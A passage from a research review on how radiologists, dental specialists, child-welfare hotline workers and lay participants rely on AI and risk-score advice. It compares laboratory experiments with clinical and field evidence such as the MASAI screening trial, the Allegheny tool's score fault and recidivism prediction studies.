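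For each possible abnormality, participants used a slider to rate how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3 percent, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their error by 4.0 percent.

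The average combines gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist would have been unsure without them, and did harm when the radiologist would have been confident, and usually right, that there was no abnormality.

To explain how more information could make anyone less accurate, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. Their model can be written as:

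log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

Odds are the probability that the abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. If b is larger, the person shows automation bias. The radiologists showed automation neglect.

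They also made a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of an abnormality at 20 percent. The AI gives a prediction that is eight times as likely if the abnormality is present. But the AI is reacting largely to the same shadow, so given what the radiologist already knows, its prediction should only double the odds. Here is what happens under different ways of combining the two:

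| How the radiologist combines the evidence | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 20% |
| Allows for the overlap, as an ideal reasoner would | 33% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight | 67% |
| Ignores the overlap and gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) | 41% |

The radiologist in the last row underweights the AI and still ends up too close to its estimate. If this radiologist orders follow-up whenever the probability exceeds 40 percent, the AI has caused an unnecessary test. Ignoring the overlap can make decisions worse, whereas Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that underweighting alone cannot, because the person would only move too little in the right direction.

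So the labels "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" may be too simple to describe what radiologists do. Training them to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake but, in cases like this one, make the second more harmful. The researchers calculate that it would be better to give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The hybrid confirmation tree similarly keeps the first human judgment separate from the AI's.

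The underweighting appears to be general. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, compares its participants with these radiologists and finds automation neglect in both groups. Like Ana, both groups gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

Valuers and doctors are supposed to have an advantage over crowd workers because they have information the AI lacks, but AI advice may reduce that advantage. The working paper *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with varied access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most informative. With AI, radiologists engaged less with the history and did worst in those same cases. Some reduction is rational, because the history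 adds less when the AI prediction is good, but the reduction was about 2.6 times what the paper's model of rational updating allows. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant change in the average value of history when AI was present, so the loss may be confined to cases where the history matters most.

### The same radiologists in the clinic and the laboratory

In all of these experiments, doctors knew that their answers would not affect a patient. In *The "Laboratory" Effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues examined how much this kind of setting affects performance, though without AI advice. Nine radiologists took part in an experiment where they reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. In the clinic, they had performed better on average and differed less from one another. Researchers can therefore misjudge both how good professionals are and how much they vary, even when they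 test the same people on the same images.

Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no discernible difference in accuracy between their participants and the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients. But the two groups were different people, so a difference in skill could have hidden an effect of the setting. Gur and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same radiologists in both settings.

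One reason for a laboratory effect is that researchers usually include a higher proportion of scans showing disease than readers would see in practice. In breast screening, only a few women in every thousand have cancer, so a representative set of 100 mammograms might contain no cancers for readers to detect. Readers who notice or expect the added cancers have good reason to become more suspicious.

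Enrichment also changes how much attention an AI alert deserves. Consider software that detects blood clots in the lungs. According to a meta-analysis, such software catches 88 percent of clots on average and correctly clears 86 percent of scans without one. Here is what this implies for 1,000 patients:

| Share of patients with a clot | Correct alerts | False alerts | Chance that an alert is right |
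|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in a hospital | 88 | 126 | 41% |
| 50%, as in an enriched experiment | 440 | 70 | 86% |

Accepting nearly every alert is sensible in the experiment but would be far too trusting in the hospital, and a radiologist who brings hospital habits into the experiment will look too sceptical. The software is equally good at telling clots from healthy vessels in both settings, so a researcher who reports only that measure will miss the difference in how much its alerts should be trusted.

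Another reason is that doctors' answers in an experiment have no consequences. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a doctor acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If missing a clot is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, the doctor should act once the odds pass one to four, a probability of 20 percent. In an experiment, the doctor has to imagine these harms. This could raise or lower measured reliance, because a doctor who worries less than usual about missed clots will dismiss more alerts, and one who worries less about unnecessary treatment will accept more.

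According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch thinks users who feel accountable for their decisions may show less automation bias, but his mammography experiment did not test this. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accuracy and found no significant difference in the results. However, missing out on a bonus is much less serious than missing a cancer.

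### What ten dental specialists found unrealistic

Experts can also point out mismatches that researchers haven't thought of. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, set out to compare two interfaces for a system that classifies photographs of mouth lesions as cancer, ulcers or injuries. Ten dental specialists, three with less than two years' experience and three with more than 15, made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answer. In interviews, the specialists described three ways the study differed from their normal work.

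The first was timing. The experiment presented one case after another and asked for an immediate decision on each, whereas the specialists expected to consult an AI only occasionally, mainly for complex or ambiguous cases. Turchi and colleagues note that earlier research suggests long uninterrupted runs of decisions encourage complacency, so an experiment can produce some of the over-reliance it measures. But if specialists consult the AI only when they are unsure, they will be asking for advice when they are least able to check it.

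The specialists also wanted more information about the patient. One senior clinician said, "We don't actually work this way," and listed braces, smoking and age as things that influence a diagnosis. The researchers suggest adding these facts to the interface, even though the AI can't use them, so that clinicians can combine them with its output. But the chest X-ray experiments give some reason to doubt that clinicians would make full use of the facts once they see an AI prediction.

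Finally, the researchers had measured diagnostic accuracy and ease of use, while the specialists also cared about how confident they were and how harmful a mistake would be. An accuracy score treats mistaking cancer for an ulcer and mistaking an ulcer for cancer as equal errors, but missing the cancer could kill the patient.

In the interface comparison, one version revealed information in stages to make people think and rely less on the AI. The average weight of advice instead rose from 0.10 to 0.14, particularly among novices. One participant said this version seemed to have "a machine that thinks". With ten people, the difference could easily be chance, and more reliance isn't necessarily over-reliance. But the result suggests that the benefit of cognitive forcing might not transfer, because a delay meant to make users think may also make the system look more thoughtful.

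### Measured reliance in a hospital

The most detailed record of reliance in real care comes from an American hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism (blood clots in the lungs). *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans signed off by 389 radiologists. About half of the scans were from after the AI was introduced. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan up the queue and displayed an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. The alert nearly always appeared after the radiologist had opened the scan.

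Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84 percent of the cases the AI flagged and agreed with the AI in 97 percent of the cases it did not flag. These figures measure agreement, not influence. A radiologist who ignored the AI and never diagnosed a clot would agree with all of its negative results. The hospital did not record what radiologists thought before the alert, so nobody can calculate a weight of advice. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1 percent of scans before the hospital adopted the AI and 10.3 percent afterwards. This suggests either that the AI rarely changed a diagnosis or that the changes in each direction cancelled out.

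The rejections are more informative, because a radiologist who rejects an alert has clearly not followed it. Radiologists rejected almost 30 percent of alerts in the first year and about 12 percent by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, stopped checking them properly, or worried about liability if they overruled an alert and missed a clot. The first would be appropriate reliance and the second over-reliance, but the data can't distinguish them.

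A laboratory experiment that lasts an afternoon could not have predicted this change, whatever its cause. The high rejection rate in the first year resembles the underweighting that Agarwal and colleagues measured in radiologists using an unfamiliar system. If the resemblance is not a coincidence, experiments with a new system may describe the first months of its use better than later years.

Individual radiologists also differed widely. Even after five years, some rejected half of the alerts and others accepted nearly all of them. Some of this variation must be chance, because the typical radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and would have seen around seven alerts a year.

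The protective effect of experience did not show up clearly. The most experienced quarter of radiologists agreed with 80.6 percent of alerts, and those with six to ten years' experience agreed with 87.2 percent, but the differences between groups were not significant. This is compatible with the mammography and aneurysm experiments, which separated right advice from wrong, because these figures only measure overall agreement. Two radiologists could each reject 15 percent of alerts, one rejecting mainly false alarms and the other mainly real clots. Agarwal and colleagues cite similar laboratory evidence, a later analysis of their own data which found that radiologists' characteristics did not predict how much AI helped them. A hospital probably can't identify who will use AI well from years of experience alone.

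Evidence from real care also covers advice from people. In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and the second may know what the first decided. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that the two agreed more often when the first reader was the more experienced. Lay participants in the laboratory likewise responded more readily to the source they expected to be better. So the tendency to defer to an adviser with higher standing seems to persist when mistakes have consequences. The screening study found no adverse effect on the service's outcomes.

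### Trials that measure care

The largest randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk of cancer, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

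Earlier results had shown that screening with AI found more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The main results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the other group had 1.76. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, and the results showed that it was no worse. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

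The MASAI results might surprise someone who had read only the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and expected AI to make screening worse, but they don't show that radiologists have stopped following wrong suggestions. They describe a whole system, in which the AI also decided how many people looked at each image, and they don't include how often radiologists accepted a wrong mark or dismissed a right one. Screening could improve even if radiologists accepted the marks uncritically, but the radiologists would then offer little protection if the AI began to fail.

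A study in Kenya recorded more about how clinicians responded to advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care company in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language-model assistant that checked their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. The clinician then decided what to do.

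Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI, which supplied the model, ran the study with Penda, so both had an interest in a good result.

Among clinicians with the assistant, the share of visits that ended with a red signal still showing fell from more than a third early on to about a fifth after Penda began actively encouraging staff to use the tool. This is evidence that clinicians acted on the advice, and that the way an organisation introduces a system can change how much they do so. Online experiments usually have no managers or colleagues to encourage participants. However, a signal turns green when the clinician does what the model advises, even if the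 advice is wrong.

### After the AI is switched off

Relying on AI can also affect the decisions doctors make without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps in the bowel. Doctors then performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after.

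In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that they had become used to the AI pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may also have changed. Reduced effort is also an inference, because the study measured detection, which is an outcome of care, and not how carefully the doctors searched.

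The usual advice-and-revision experiment is badly suited to finding such an effect. Portela and colleagues saw something related when online participants who expected advice made worse first estimates, but the Polish doctors did worse when they knew they would have no help.

Wang and Baiocchi's framework separates effects that such studies tend to mix. The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses AI. The habituation effect is the further change after repeated use, and the two add up to the overall effect of having AI all along. If AI at first prevents five errors per 100 patients but habituation then causes four more, the overall effect is one fewer error per 100 patients. The skilling effect is the difference between people who lose the AI after using it and people who never had it.

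By this definition, the Polish study only approximates a skilling effect, because it compares doctors with their earlier selves and has no group that never used AI. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising when doctors start and stop using a system, with some doctors having it throughout and others never having it. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

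## Does the laboratory predict what child-welfare workers do with risk scores?

When someone in the United States reports that a child may be abused or neglected, a child-welfare agency must decide whether to investigate the family. There is widespread interest in using risk assessment instruments for this decision. A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

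Much of the research concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. A hotline worker hears the caller's allegation and can look up the family's records, which contain hundreds of items, including past contact with the agency and criminal history. The tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score from either model for any child in the family, then decides whether to investigate.

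If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

### When the tool displayed the wrong score

A fault in the Allegheny tool accidentally gave hotline workers some false scores, which researchers could not ethically have done on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how workers respond to errors. The county's databases sometimes returned a zero to the tool instead of a count or a "yes", so part of a family's history could be missing from the score. The researchers compared the score that workers saw with the score the model should have produced. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

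The researchers left out cases that had no score, cases that the law required the agency to investigate, and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced, with 27,575 records for individual children.

The workers took the tool's scores into account. After it was introduced, they investigated more of the highest-scoring cases and fewer low-scoring ones, while the overall share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

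Workers often investigated even when the displayed score was too low. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. When the correct score called for the mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations tended to support these choices. In the 11-to-15 range, the agency later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases.

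Workers were less successful at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that had the label only because of the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no equally clear sign that workers discounted overestimates among lower scores.

If a mistaken label counts as wrong advice, 57 percent is an over-reliance rate, and it falls between the 48 and 64 percent in the nutrition experiment. But the wrong advice may not have caused all of these decisions, because workers investigated 45 percent of all cases, and a family that should have scored 17 might have worried them without any label.

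The hotline workers differed more clearly from laboratory participants when the risk scores were too low. They mostly avoided errors of omission, in which people miss something because the advice missed it. In the nutrition experiment, people were much less likely to find the main source of carbohydrates after seeing advice that overlooked it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Workers knew what the caller had said, and they could still see the correct history in the records system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave a score without explaining it or showing the facts behind it. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

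### What the fault can and cannot tell us

The fault created a natural experiment, because something outside the researchers' control changed the scores that workers saw. But it did not affect families at random. A family whose score was too low had a more worrying history than the score suggested, and would look worse to anyone who read the file. Workers who never looked at the score could therefore have produced the pattern of 60 and 30 percent. The results show that workers did not follow the score blindly, but they don't establish that workers noticed it was wrong.

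After the county introduced the tool, the investigation rate for cases that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58 to 71 percent. But workers investigated these cases about equally often whether the label appeared or the fault hid it. Something besides the label may have contributed to the rise, or the cases with hidden labels may have involved unusually alarming calls.

This kind of error was also easy to catch, because the records contradicted the score. When a model makes a bad prediction from accurate records, workers have no such contradiction to notice. Laboratory experiments in which the AI is wrong for no visible reason may be a better guide to those cases.

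Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed the fault with regression methods in a follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They again found that workers overrode most of the mistaken recommendations and avoided errors of omission, but with a slight tendency to follow wrong scores where declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval. Online experiments usually let participants reject advice without asking anyone, so they leave out this source of over-reliance.

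In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, less-experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Newer workers may have relied on the tool more. However, senior workers were also far more likely to investigate at any given score, which could lower their agreement with the tool even if they considered it just as much. If newer workers do rely on it more, the workers who coped well with the fault may not be typical of those who replace them.

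### Overrides and racial disparity

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what Allegheny workers did with what would have happened if the score alone had decided. The county then supplied corrected data, and the same team reran the numbers. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, give these figures for cases where workers had a choice:

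| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, investigating every high-risk case | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, investigating only mandatory cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

The researchers compared the second and third rows and concluded that workers reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 points. This comparison slightly favors the workers, because the high-risk rule would investigate more families than they did. The last row, derived from the researchers' counts of children at each risk level, shows that even a much stricter rule would have produced a larger disparity than the workers did.

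But the first two rows are almost identical. Workers went on investigating Black and white children at about the same rates as before, so they may have kept a disparity out of their decisions rather than corrected one. Fogliato and colleagues similarly found that introducing the tool did not affect disparities.

The reanalysis also reversed one result. In the original data, decisions based on the score alone were more accurate than the workers' (51.0 versus 46.5 percent). In the corrected data, the workers' decisions were more accurate (50.4 versus 48.4 percent). Stapleton and colleagues now think their analyses support no clear conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that the workers and the tool had different goals. A 2022 blog post by the research group GroupLens describes a worker who looked at a parent's criminal record only for signs of drug abuse, because a prison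 term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

### How workers reason about a score

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) identified four influences on how far workers relied on such a tool: information they had about a family that the model lacked, their beliefs about the tool's strengths and weaknesses compared with their own, pressure and incentives from their organisation, and their awareness that the tool predicted something different from what they were trying to decide.

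Only the second has a close equivalent in most online experiments. A crowd worker may doubt an AI's estimate of an apartment's price, but usually has no information about the apartment that the model lacks. They also have no manager who monitors disagreements and no reason to think the price is the wrong thing to estimate.

Researchers have since observed workers discussing scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams reviewed 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a tool that also gives scores from 1 to 20, and had randomly assigned teams to see the score or not.

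Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained that the tool overemphasized the past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, but they did not find that workers resisted the tool on principle.

A single weight of advice would misrepresent this behaviour, because it would average a strong response to a score of 20 with almost no response to a score of 10. The transcripts cover only the first months of use, and the teams knew researchers were recording them. Still, the Douglas County workers look more like the national security professionals who discounted advice than like the crowd workers who followed it.

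### A randomised trial in Colorado

In both counties, researchers could see what workers did with scores but not whether children were safer as a result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this in a trial covering 4,681 children in another large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years, but only for a randomly chosen half of families.

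The score summarised family history and left out the current allegation. Workers could already look up nearly everything it used. They didn't have to consult the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the children to hospital records from across the state. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs, into one index. The main results were:

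| Measure | Effect of giving workers the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injuries | −21% | 0.068 |
| Share of children in the worst 1 percent for harm | −60% | 0.004 |

The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not conclusive. The effect on the main index is only just significant at the 5 percent level, and the effect on injuries is not significant. The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1 percent. They found no significant change in how often people reported the children again or the agency removed them.

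Workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores, so by the usual measures they hardly relied on the tool. But they seem to have chosen different children to investigate. When the score was available, later harm among the children they did not investigate was 0.06 standard deviations lower, although this difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries more often in the families they visited, by about 5 percentage points from a base of 6 percent.

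The teams' notes suggest an explanation. When workers had the score, they wrote more about who was in the household and about what was new or urgent. Grimon and Mills think that the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to the current allegation. If so, advice can improve a decision without pulling it towards the recommendation. A laboratory study that measured only agreement or the weight of advice would not detect that improvement.

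The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, outcomes looked slightly better when people decided with its help, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people using the tool would outperform automation is therefore too strong.

The score also appears to have reduced a racial disparity, unlike the Allegheny tool. Without the score, workers were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children. With it, the rates were similar. But only 170 Black children took part, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children.

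The Douglas County transcripts came from a larger trial that found smaller effects. According to Grimon and Mills, that trial could not detect changes in children's outcomes because the pandemic disrupted it and it used a different method of randomising cases. The two trials therefore don't necessarily conflict.

### Why there is no sale price to check against

A hotline has no equivalent of the recorded sale prices in the apartment experiments. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, explain why with a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show what influences what. Three features of the diagram matter most here:

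- **The recorded outcome may mismeasure harm.** A worker cares about whether a child will suffer abuse or neglect, which the diagram calls Y*. A model has to predict something in the data, such as removal from home, called Y. Some children suffer harm that nobody records, and an agency may remove a child who would have been safe at home.
- **The decision alters the outcome.** An arrow runs from the decision, D, to both Y* and Y. An investigation can prevent harm, and it can also lead to a removal that would not otherwise have happened.
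- **The worker sees facts that the model does not.** The model has the administrative records, called X. The worker also has other information, called Z, such as what the caller said and how certain the caller sounded.

Suppose ten children will suffer serious harm unless someone intervenes. One worker investigates all ten. The agency's help keeps six of them safe at home, and the other four go into foster care. A second worker investigates none of them, so none enters foster care. If researchers judge each decision by whether the child entered foster care, they will mark the first worker wrong six times out of ten and the second worker right every time, even though the second worker left all ten children in danger.

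This is why Stapleton and colleagues were cautious about accuracy even before their result reversed. It also makes over-reliance and under-reliance hard to identify. A worker who closes a case with a score of 19 has rejected the advice, but a researcher can't call this under-reliance without knowing what an investigation would have achieved.

Grimon and Mills avoided part of the problem by measuring hospital visits, which don't depend on whether the agency investigated in the way that foster care does. Random assignment also let them compare two groups of similar children without deciding the right answer for each child. But this method shows only whether access to a tool improves decisions on average, not in which cases a worker followed bad advice.

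### From counting jellybeans to answering a hotline

Guerdan and colleagues use the same diagram to judge whether a laboratory result is likely to hold for a real system. Researchers first ask whether the decision affects the outcome. They then use knowledge of the field to identify the real system's other problems, such as a poor measure of the outcome. Finally, they check whether the laboratory task shares these features.

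Their example is an experiment by Park and colleagues, who had people estimate the number of jellybeans in a picture with an algorithm's help. Park and colleagues tested whether people did better if they had to wait between seeing the picture and seeing the recommendation. A designer might want to know whether to build the same delay into a hotline tool. Here is how the tasks compare:

| Question | Counting jellybeans | Pricing a New York apartment from past sales | Deciding whether to investigate a family |
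|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision change the outcome? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the record capture what matters? | Yes | Mostly | Only partly |
| Does the person know things the model doesn't? | Hardly any | Hardly any | Yes, including the allegation |

A guess about the number of jellybeans in a picture doesn't change the number, and the correct count is not in dispute. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that the result is most likely to hold for real tasks that are similar in these respects. Identifying current forest cover from satellite images might be one such task. The hotline differs from the jellybean task on all three questions.

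A delay might still make hotline workers think for longer before they see a score, just as it might for people counting jellybeans, and researchers could check this by recording what workers look up. The claim that a delay makes decisions more accurate is much harder to transfer to a hotline, because there are no known correct answers to check the decisions against. So the framework is probably more useful for judging claims about the quality of decisions than claims about how people think.

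The framework also deliberately leaves out people's training and how they work. A laboratory task could match the hotline on all three questions and still use crowd workers who have never read a case file. The framework is best seen as a way to find specific mismatches, as Thorndike asked his critics to do, rather than as a test that a study can pass.

Most existing experiments would differ from a hotline in at least one of these ways. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 studies of people making predictions with algorithms. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the recorded outcome as the true one, gave the person and the model the same information, and assumed that decisions did not affect outcomes. The other six each relaxed only some of these conditions, for instance by giving people information the AI lacked. None of the 72 experimentally varied the effect of a decision on the outcome.

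The reviewers also found no experiment that could distinguish justified doubt about a model that predicts the wrong thing from unjustified distrust of algorithms. An agency running a hotline needs to know the difference, because it should encourage workers to use the score more if they are rejecting good warnings, but change the model if they are rejecting predictions of the wrong thing.

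## How much did study design shape the recidivism experiments?

Researchers studying AI advice often ask participants to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, because they can check those predictions against what happened, whereas decisions at a child-welfare hotline have no recorded right answers. Between 2018 and 2021, several teams ran related experiments that varied parts of the design, and their conclusions varied too. All the participants were lay people, so the series shows how much the task and the measures matter even when the kind of participant stays the same.

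### Five facts and instant feedback

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people with little or no experience of criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a widely used American risk assessment tool. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of previous adult and juvenile offences (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*). Participants predicted, yes or no, whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and immediately learned whether they were right. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

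The result cast doubt on the main reason for using such tools, which is that they are supposed to predict better than people. But Lin and colleagues suspected that the design had made the task unusually easy for people. The most predictive facts had been picked out for participants, and the feedback let them learn as they went. Police had rearrested 48 percent of the defendants, so participants who expected about half to be rearrested were close to the true rate.

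Judges often lack these advantages. Their files include lawyers' arguments, victims' statements and other material that may be inconsistent or have no bearing on risk. They may never find out what happened to the people they release. Some of the outcomes they worry about most, such as violent crime, are also much rarer than rearrest in general.

### Taking away the feedback

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 new Mechanical Turk workers, who made 32,250 predictions. They randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not. They also asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, and counted anything above 50 percent as a prediction of rearrest. For the Florida defendants, some participants predicted rearrest for any crime and others predicted rearrest for a violent one. These are the shares of correct predictions:

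| Who or what predicts | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Violent rearrest (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own statistical model | 68% | 89% |
| Answering "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

(The figures for participants with feedback use only their last 10 answers, by which time they had learned from the first 40.)

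The first column shows a replication of Dressel and Farid's result, and removing the feedback made little difference there. In the second column, the tool has a clear advantage, and removing the feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 23 percentage points.

The second column looks so different because participants overestimated how often defendants commit violent crimes. If police later arrest 11 of 100 defendants for violence, a participant who is right 60 percent of the time makes 40 mistakes. At most 11 of these can be missed rearrests, so at least 29 are wrong predictions of violence. The researchers had repeatedly told participants the base rate, but people often neglect such figures. Participants who got feedback saw for themselves that most defendants were not rearrested, and gradually predicted rearrest less often.

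Lin and colleagues found the same general pattern in two other sets of offenders. In one, from a midwestern state, 29 percent reoffended, and in the other, from a southwestern state, 9 percent did. Dressel and Farid's finding was therefore correct for the conditions they tested, but it was a poor predictor of results under other conditions.

### Why 89 percent can mean very little

The last row of the table shows a problem with the comparison. If only 11 percent of defendants are rearrested for violence, a rule that predicts "no" for everyone is right 89 percent of the time, the same as COMPAS. Yet the rule is useless to a court because it doesn't indicate which defendants are more dangerous.

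Lin and colleagues therefore also measured ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), the same measure that the Catalan researchers used to compare online participants with justice professionals. Here is how three imaginary forecasters would do with the 100 defendants:

| Forecaster | Estimate for the 11 who are rearrested | Estimate for the other 89 | Correct yes/no predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
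| Gives everyone the same low risk | 5% | 5% | 89% | 0.5 |
| Ranks perfectly with low estimates | 40% | 5% | 89% | 1 |
| Ranks perfectly with high estimates | 90% | 55% | 11% | 1 |

The first two have the same accuracy, although one uses no information about individual defendants and the other ranks them perfectly by risk. The third ranks them as well as the second but predicts rearrest for everyone. So the participants' 60 percent is mainly evidence that their estimates were too high, and only weak evidence about how well they could distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones.

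When people had only a few facts about each defendant and no feedback, they generally ranked defendants by risk about as well as a statistical model that used the same facts. This is plausible, since a person can easily remember that young defendants with many previous arrests are a higher risk.

### Adding more facts

For the two other sets of offenders, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of giving participants more information. Some participants saw only an offender's age, gender and number of past arrests, while others saw age, gender and a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as "has a serious drinking problem that interferes with work". The extra information barely changed participants' accuracy or how well they ranked offenders, but it improved the statistical model's ranking.

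To illustrate the difference, the researchers imagined an agency that can supervise only the half of offenders it considers most likely to reoffend. Choosing half at random would include 50 percent of future reoffenders. In the group where 9 percent reoffended, the half that participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of the reoffenders, compared with 74 percent for the existing instrument and 80 percent for the researchers' model. In the group where 29 percent reoffended, the figures were 57 percent for participants, 62 percent for the instrument and 66 percent for the model.

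Extra information may still help a judge. Everything in the longer descriptions was also available to the model, which is designed to combine such facts. The property valuers in Vienna nearly caught up with a model once they could use their normal methods, but they had sources that the model lacked and years of practice in using them.

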